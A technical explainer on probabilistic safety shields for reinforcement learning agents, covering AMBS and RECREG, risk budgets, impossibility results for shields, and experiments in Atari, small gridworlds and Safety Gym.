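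**Replacing the check with a learned value.** A learned function can estimate the violation probability, so a decision takes one table lookup or one network evaluation instead of thousands of simulated steps. Goodall and Belardinelli's tabular version runs at 2,000 to 2,600 frames per second, about as fast as ordinary Q-learning. It learns a separate value for each number of remaining steps, so a longer horizon needs more memory and training.

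The learned estimates have no stated error bound at any given moment. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that they become correct in the long run if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair. With a fixed learning rate, the estimates keep fluctuating. Suppose an action leads straight to a violation with probability 0.02, the threshold θ is 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.1, one of the values used in their Q-learning experiments. A violation raises an estimate near zero to about 0.1, and each attempt without a violation then lowers it by 10%, so it falls back below the threshold after 22 such attempts in a row. About 60% of the time, the estimate would be too low and the action would be approved.

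A user can also run the full check only when the learned value is close to θ or above it. This saves most of the computing time if few situations are risky, but the full check won't run in a dangerous situation if the learned value is wrongly well below θ.

### Choosing a method

| Method | When to use it | Cost per decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checking | The states fit in a table, or the reachable chain is small enough to build | H passes over all transitions, or one lookup if the results are already stored | Becomes infeasible as states and transitions multiply |
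| Sampling | The state space is very large, continuous or based on images | Up to m · H policy and model evaluations, with a wait of at least H steps in sequence | Sampling error, and high cost when θ is small |
| Learned estimate | There is no time for rollouts, or a cheap first filter is enough | One lookup or network evaluation | No error bound for the individual decision |

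## Using the check to approve or replace actions, and what experiments found

A developer who checks a policy before release can respond to a failed check by training the policy further. A shield runs the check while the agent is acting, so after a failed check it needs another action straight away. That action comes from a backup policy, which tries only to avoid violations. The policy that pursues reward is the task policy. Each step goes as follows:

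1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model simulates m rollouts that begin with this action.
3. If the estimated violation probability is at most θ, the agent carries out the action.
4. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

Nothing checks the backup policy's choice in step 4. It may be risky too, but the shield has no better option.

An engineer can sometimes write the backup policy by hand, such as full braking for a car. Otherwise the agent has to learn it. Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 system uses DreamerV3 to train a second policy inside the world model to keep predicted costs low. The tabular version of their 2026 system, RECREG, uses "eventual discounting", under which a violation counts the same whenever it happens. With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.99, a violation 200 steps away would count only 13% as much as an immediate one, so the backup policy might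 learn to postpone violations instead of avoiding them.

### Whose behaviour the rollouts simulate

In approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), the 2023 system, the task policy chooses every simulated action after the proposed one. AMBS therefore estimates the risk of letting the task policy continue for H steps without a shield. RECREG simulates the proposed action and then switches to the backup policy, so it estimates the risk of a violation if the agent takes this one action and then retreats.

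The diver rule shows the difference. Imagine a submarine that always stays eight steps below the surface, a task policy that would keep collecting divers past the deadline, and a backup policy that heads straight up. If nothing is random, each shield first intervenes in the automaton state shown here, where the index is the number of steps left:

| Shield | H = 5 | H = 15 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
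| AMBS | w₅ (too late) | w₁₅ | w₃₀ |
| RECREG | w₅ (too late) | w₈ | w₈ |

At H = 5, both shields notice the danger when the submarine can no longer reach the surface in time. Beyond that, the horizon affects them differently. AMBS intervenes earlier as H grows, and at H = 50 it takes over at the moment of the pick-up. RECREG makes the same decisions at any horizon of eight steps or more, and leaves the task policy in control for 22 steps after the pick-up. (With random dynamics, a longer horizon can make RECREG stricter too, because the backup policy has more time to fail.)

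AMBS never estimates whether the backup policy would succeed, so it can reject an action too late for that policy to prevent a violation. RECREG does estimate this, but a badly trained backup policy makes nearly every action look dangerous, and the shield then switches to that same policy. The world model also has to be accurate in the situations where the backup policy acts, which may be rare in the data. Neither AMBS nor RECREG offers much protection early in training, which Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge for AMBS.

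A shield can also disrupt the task policy's learning. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a Safety Gym vehicle whose best route leads through a hazard. The task policy steers towards the hazard, the shield brakes, and control keeps switching between them. Their 2024 version of the shield adds a simple penalty for predicted future costs to the task policy's training, so that it learns to plan a safer route. This penalty appeared to become unstable in runs of 10 million frames, while two more complex penalties were more stable. One of these reduces the learning signal from simulated runs that break the rule.

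Tabular RECREG instead gives each rejected action a value of zero. Its convergence proof requires non-negative rewards, so that zero is the lowest possible value. Media Streaming violates this condition because the agent receives −1 whenever it chooses "fast". Unless the code shifts the rewards, a rejected action can have a higher value than a permitted one.

### Limiting the risk of a whole episode

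A risk of 0.01 at every step can add up to near certainty over an episode. In RECREG, the shield's thresholds θ_t, one for each step t, add up to at most ε, the risk that the user accepts over the whole episode. For an episode of T steps, the simplest choice is a threshold of ε/T at each step. For an endless episode, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest a shrinking series, which allows about 0.61ε at the first step and 0.00006ε at the hundredth.

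To see why this limits the total risk, let b(x) be the probability that the backup policy, acting alone from product state x, breaks the requirement before the episode ends. Let b(x, a) be the same probability if action a comes first. If x is a violation state, b(x) = 1. We then track b(x_t) through a shielded episode.

1. When the backup policy acts, b stays the same on average, because b(x_t) already averages over everything that the backup policy might do next.
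2. When the shield approves a task action a, the average of b at the next step is b(x_t, a), which is at most θ_t. The average has therefore risen by at most θ_t.
3. Over the whole episode, the average of b rises from b(x₀) by at most the sum of the thresholds.
4. At the end, b is 1 in every episode with a violation and 0 in every other, so its average is the probability of a violation.

The total risk is therefore at most

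b(x₀) + θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + …

The task policy can be anything, even one that always proposes the most dangerous action. But the proof has four conditions:

- The shield must know b(x, a) or a reliable upper bound on it.
- The estimate must cover the rest of the episode. A check over H steps does this only with an extra assumption, such as the existence of a finite H*.
- The backup policy that acts must be the one that the shield simulated, and it must not change during the episode.
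- The thresholds must be fixed in advance.

Theorem 1 of *RECREG* is stated as a slightly stronger result, that the total risk is at most ε whenever b(x₀) is below ε and the thresholds sum to at most ε. The proof leaves out the risk from the backup policy's actions before the last approved task action. For a counterexample, let ε = 0.01, with two steps and a threshold of 0.005 for each. At the first step the shield rejects the proposed action, and the backup policy's action fails with probability 0.009. If it succeeds, the agent reaches a state where the backup policy is perfectly safe, and the shield approves a task action with a risk of 0.004. All the theorem's conditions hold, but the total risk is 0.009 + 0.991 × 0.004, or about 0.013. The fix is to subtract b(x₀) from ε before dividing the rest among the steps.

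Equal thresholds are wasteful if most steps are harmless, so Goodall and Belardinelli describe a flexible budget, which the small-environment experiments apparently used. After each step, the shield subtracts only the action's immediate risk and adjusts the remainder to account for the agent's survival. If "immediate" means a violation on the very next step, this rule can fail badly. For example, a robot walking along a ledge might slip off with probability 0.0099 per step and hit the ground one step later, while the backup policy would walk away safely. With ε = 0.01, the shield approves the first step along the ledge. Because the immediate risk is zero, the budget never shrinks and the shield approves every later step too. After 100 steps, the probability that the robot has fallen is about 63%.

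A sound alternative is to keep a running total of how much each approved action raises the backup policy's risk, b(x, a) − b(x). The argument above still works if this total never exceeds ε − b(x₀) on any run. In the example, the first step along the ledge adds 0.0099 to the total, and the shield rejects the second.

### How many rollouts a small budget needs

Mini Pacman has a risk limit of 0.01 and an episode length of 100 steps, so dividing the limit equally gives each step a threshold of 0.0001 (ignoring the backup policy's starting risk). Certifying one action at that threshold with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 rollouts, all without a violation. If an action's true risk is a tenth of the threshold, this rule still rejects it 37% of the time, as it does with larger thresholds.

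The episode limit can hold with far fewer rollouts, because it doesn't require confidence in every decision. Suppose the shield approves an action only after m clean rollouts. An action with risk q then passes with probability (1 − q)^m, so it adds at most q(1 − q)^m to the average risk. This bound is small for very dangerous actions, which almost never pass, and for nearly harmless ones, which add little risk when they do. It is largest when q ≈ 1/m, at about 1/(2.718·m). Over 100 steps, about 3,700 clean rollouts per decision keep the total at 0.01. The shield would then reject an action with a risk of 0.00001, a tenth of the threshold, less than 4% of the time.

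Neither figure includes model error. At H = 30, a one-step error α of just 0.0000033 would make the allowance Hα as large as the whole threshold of 0.0001.

### Why a safe shield must block some safe policies

Ideally, a shield would keep every policy within the risk limit and never interfere with a policy that is within it. Classical shields, which allow no risk, can do both. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can do both in general when the limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

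Their counterexample has five states. A run begins by moving to one of two states, each with probability one half. Both states have a safe action and a fatal action, which leads to certain failure. The risk limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the two states is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When a run reaches the first state, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the second. If the shield permits the fatal action in both states, it permits the policy that always fails, and if it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

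Heck and colleagues compare several designs by these two standards:

| Shield | Keeps every policy within the limit? | Leaves every safe policy alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, permitting only the safest actions | Yes | Only if the limit is zero |
| δ-shield, comparing each action with the safest one | No | No |
| Optimistic, assuming the safest behaviour on other branches | No | Yes |
| Pessimistic, assuming the worst behaviour on other branches | Yes | No |
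| Saturated | Yes | No, but it could not permit any more policies and stay safe |

The δ-shield fails the first test because it judges each action separately. In another of the paper's examples, a run passes through three states and fails with probability 0.1 if every choice is the safest one. One risky choice raises this to 0.19, and two raise it to 0.271, which is above a limit of 0.2 even though each choice looks acceptable by itself. A shield that applies a fixed threshold of 0.01 at every step, as RECREG does with DreamerV3, has the same weakness.

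Thresholds that add up to the limit avoid this problem, but they also block some safe policies. For example, a policy whose only risk in an episode is 0.009 meets a limit of 0.01, but the shield blocks it if the limit is split into 100 equal thresholds of 0.0001.

Heck and colleagues can also build a safe shield gradually from recorded choices, allowing each new choice only if the shield stays safe. They update the shield between episodes, because updating it during an episode can make it unsafe. With updates during episodes, a run of the five-state example that reaches the first state would add the fatal action there, since one fatal action is within the limit. Another run that starts with the original shield and reaches the second state would add the fatal action there instead. Each updated shield is safe, but the policy ends up taking the fatal action in both states.

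An agent can avoid the impossibility result by declaring its plans. ProbShield, a 2025 method by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, divides the permitted risk among the possible next states. In the five-state example, this could mean reserving all the risk for the first state before the run reaches it. ProbShield can therefore allow the best policy that stays within the limit, but the agent must learn a more complicated set of actions.

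### Early results on Atari games

The 2023 experiments used a threshold of 0.1 and a look-ahead of 30 steps in five Atari games. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. Goodall and Belardinelli compared AMBS with unmodified DreamerV3 and with a version that uses the augmented Lagrangian method to penalise violations and adjust the penalty during training.

| Game | Violations, DreamerV3 | Violations, penalty | Violations, AMBS | Best score, DreamerV3 | Best score, AMBS |
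|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

AMBS had the fewest violations of the three in every game, with reductions of 21% to 97% relative to DreamerV3. In Enduro, two agents without any safety mechanism had even fewer. Scores rose in some games because avoiding violations, such as losing energy or getting hit, is also good play.

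Each agent was run only once, and each score is from the best single episode of that run. The Seaquest score of 145,550 should carry little weight, because AMBS averaged about 2,400 on that game in the five-seed experiments of 2026.

### RECREG in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli tested tabular RECREG with ten random seeds and measured the share of the last 100 training episodes that had no violation. In the table below, the model-based version checks actions using a learned transition table. The "learned estimate" column comes from a row labelled "RECREG", apparently the version that learns the risk directly without a model.

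| Environment and rule | Target | Ordinary Q-learning | Learned estimate | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 0.96 | 0.000 | 0.961 | 0.985 |
| Bridge Crossing | 0.95 | 0.368 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Bridge Crossing V2 | 0.99 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| Colour Bomb, avoid B | 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| Colour Bomb, stay on B one more step | 0.95 | 0.076 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Colour Bomb V2, avoid B | 0.99 | 0.000 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
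| Colour Bomb V2, stay on B one more step | 0.99 | 0.000 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| Colour Bomb V2, ten-step rule | 0.99 | 0.000 | 0.979 | 0.996 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.396 | 0.894 | 0.984 |

Both versions are far safer than ordinary Q-learning in most environments. Goodall and Belardinelli say they match the target "in almost all cases", but this is generous, because each falls short in four of the nine rows. Some of these gaps are within the standard error, such as the model-based 0.985 ± 0.012 in Bridge Crossing V2. The target for Colour Bomb V2 is unclear, because it is 0.99 in the results but 0.975 in the description of the environment. With the lower target, the learned estimate falls short only in Mini Pacman.

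In Mini Pacman, the model-based version reached a safety probability of 0.984 ± 0.005 against a target of 0.99, so about 16 episodes in 1,000 contained a violation instead of 10. It also collected almost no food, with an average return of 0.063 out of 1. With the true transition probabilities, RECREG achieved a safety probability of 0.997 and a return of 0.995. An agent can therefore be both safe and successful in this environment, and the loss comes from having to learn and sample the model. Goodall and Belardinelli likewise attribute the shortfalls in larger state spaces to problems with estimation or exploration.

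Simpler methods sometimes did better than RECREG. When the rule in Colour Bomb was to avoid B, four methods that use penalties or cost constraints earned the full return of 1.000 and met the target, while the two RECREG versions earned 0.911 and 0.706. With known dynamics, RECREG earned more than ProbShield in all four environments where Goodall and Belardinelli compared them. But in Media Streaming, RECREG's safety probability was 0.951 ± 0.009, slightly below the target of 0.96, while ProbShield's was 0.990.

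Rules with long memory also need efficient training. For a Colour Bomb V2 rule, the version without a model learned slowly and had a low safety probability unless each recorded move updated the values for every automaton state. One move can update them all because the automaton doesn't affect how the agent moves on the grid.

### Seaquest and Safety Gym

The image-based experiments use DreamerV3 with a fixed threshold of 0.01 at every step. Theorem 1 doesn't cover them, because the thresholds add up to 270 over 27,000 steps, and because 512 rollouts barely support a risk estimate below 0.01 even when none of them is unsafe. The results therefore show how well the shield works in practice, without a theoretical guarantee.

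In Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli ran every method with five seeds on two requirements. The first, the "basic rules", is to surface only with a diver, avoid hits and not run out of oxygen, and it uses H = 30. The second, the diver rule, uses H = 50. The table gives means and standard errors, with violation rates in units of 0.0001.

| Method | Return, basic rules | Violation rate, basic rules | Return, diver rule | Violation rate, diver rule |
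|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2,440 ± 400 | 5.30 ± 0.66 | 2,440 ± 400 | 17.9 ± 5.8 |
| DreamerV3 with penalty | 706 ± 162 | 9.83 ± 1.39 | 580 ± 54 | 1.86 ± 0.89 |
| AMBS | 2,350 ± 340 | 4.20 ± 0.22 | 2,480 ± 483 | 2.00 ± 0.77 |
| RECREG | 3,140 ± 326 | 4.43 ± 0.19 | 2,700 ± 364 | 2.52 ± 0.67 |
| PPO-Lag | 506 ± 8 | 25.6 ± 0.5 | 80 ± 11 | 16.8 ± 2.2 |
| CPO | 543 ± 47 | 23.9 ± 2.0 | 342 ± 17 | 22.0 ± 4.5 |

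(PPO-Lag and CPO are established methods that limit expected costs and do not use a world model.)

The strongest result in the image-based experiments was for the diver rule, where RECREG had 86% fewer violations than unmodified DreamerV3 and its return was no lower. For the basic rules the reduction was 16%, which could be chance given the standard errors. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that following these rules is close to playing well.

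RECREG had the highest average return on both requirements, but five seeds are too few to establish that it beats AMBS. For the diver rule, RECREG's average return was 220 higher than AMBS's, and the standard error of that difference is about 600. AMBS also had slightly lower violation rates on both requirements. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for shielding than for simulating the backup policy instead of the task policy.

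In Safety Gym, a simulated vehicle drives to goals while avoiding hazards. Safety has a clear price there:

| Environment | Result | DreamerV3 | With penalty | AMBS | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Return | 22.2 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| | Violation rate | 0.0562 | 0.0111 | 0.0038 | 0.0050 |
| PointGoal2 | Return | 20.6 | 12.7 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| | Violation rate | 0.188 | 0.0337 | 0.0126 | 0.0213 |
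| CarGoal1 | Return | 17.4 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| | Violation rate | 0.0836 | 0.0444 | 0.0055 | 0.0037 |

RECREG cut the violation rate by 89% to 96% relative to DreamerV3, but in PointGoal2 and CarGoal1 it lost more than half of the return. The penalty method kept more of the return but allowed more violations. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that AMBS and RECREG performed about equally well.

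### Do the violation rates follow from the threshold and the horizon?

If a policy has a constant small risk per step, a check over H steps allows a per-step risk of up to about θ/H. The measured rates can't be compared directly with this limit because *RECREG* doesn't define what they count.

The 2026 rates are almost certainly violations per step. In the 2024 experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli counted 9,354 violations in a million frames of PointGoal1 for AMBS with the simple penalty, or 0.009 per frame. The 2026 rate of 0.0038 for AMBS is of the same order of magnitude. If it were a rate per 1,000-step episode, a million steps would contain only about four violations. The Seaquest rates also make sense only per step, although unmodified DreamerV3 had about 14 times as many violations per step in 2023. The 2023 figure covers all of training, which may explain part of the gap.

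| Experiment | H | θ/H | RECREG's violation rate | Rate divided by θ/H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, basic rules | 30 | 0.00033 | 0.00044 | 1.3 |
| Seaquest, diver rule | 50 | 0.00020 | 0.00025 | 1.3 |
| PointGoal1 | 30 | 0.00033 | 0.0050 | 15 |
| PointGoal2 | 30 | 0.00033 | 0.0213 | 64 |
| CarGoal1 | 30 | 0.00033 | 0.0037 | 11 |

The match in Seaquest is probably a coincidence. RECREG's check limits the risk of taking one action and then retreating, so it doesn't directly limit how often the shielded agent breaks the rule. Methods without a check come just as close, with violation rates of 0.00053 for unmodified DreamerV3 on the basic rules and 0.00019 for the penalty method on the diver rule. In Safety Gym the rates are 11 to 64 times θ/H, perhaps partly because a vehicle that enters a hazard can add a violation at every step until it leaves.

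No experiment in *RECREG* varies only the horizon. The two Seaquest horizons were used for different requirements, and unmodified DreamerV3 breaks the diver rule more than three times as often as the basic rules. The lower violation rate at H = 50 is therefore no evidence that a longer horizon makes the agent safer, and the returns don't show how a longer horizon affects performance. Measuring either effect would take runs on a single requirement, such as the diver rule at H = 20, 35, 50 and 80, with the same threshold, number of rollouts and training time.
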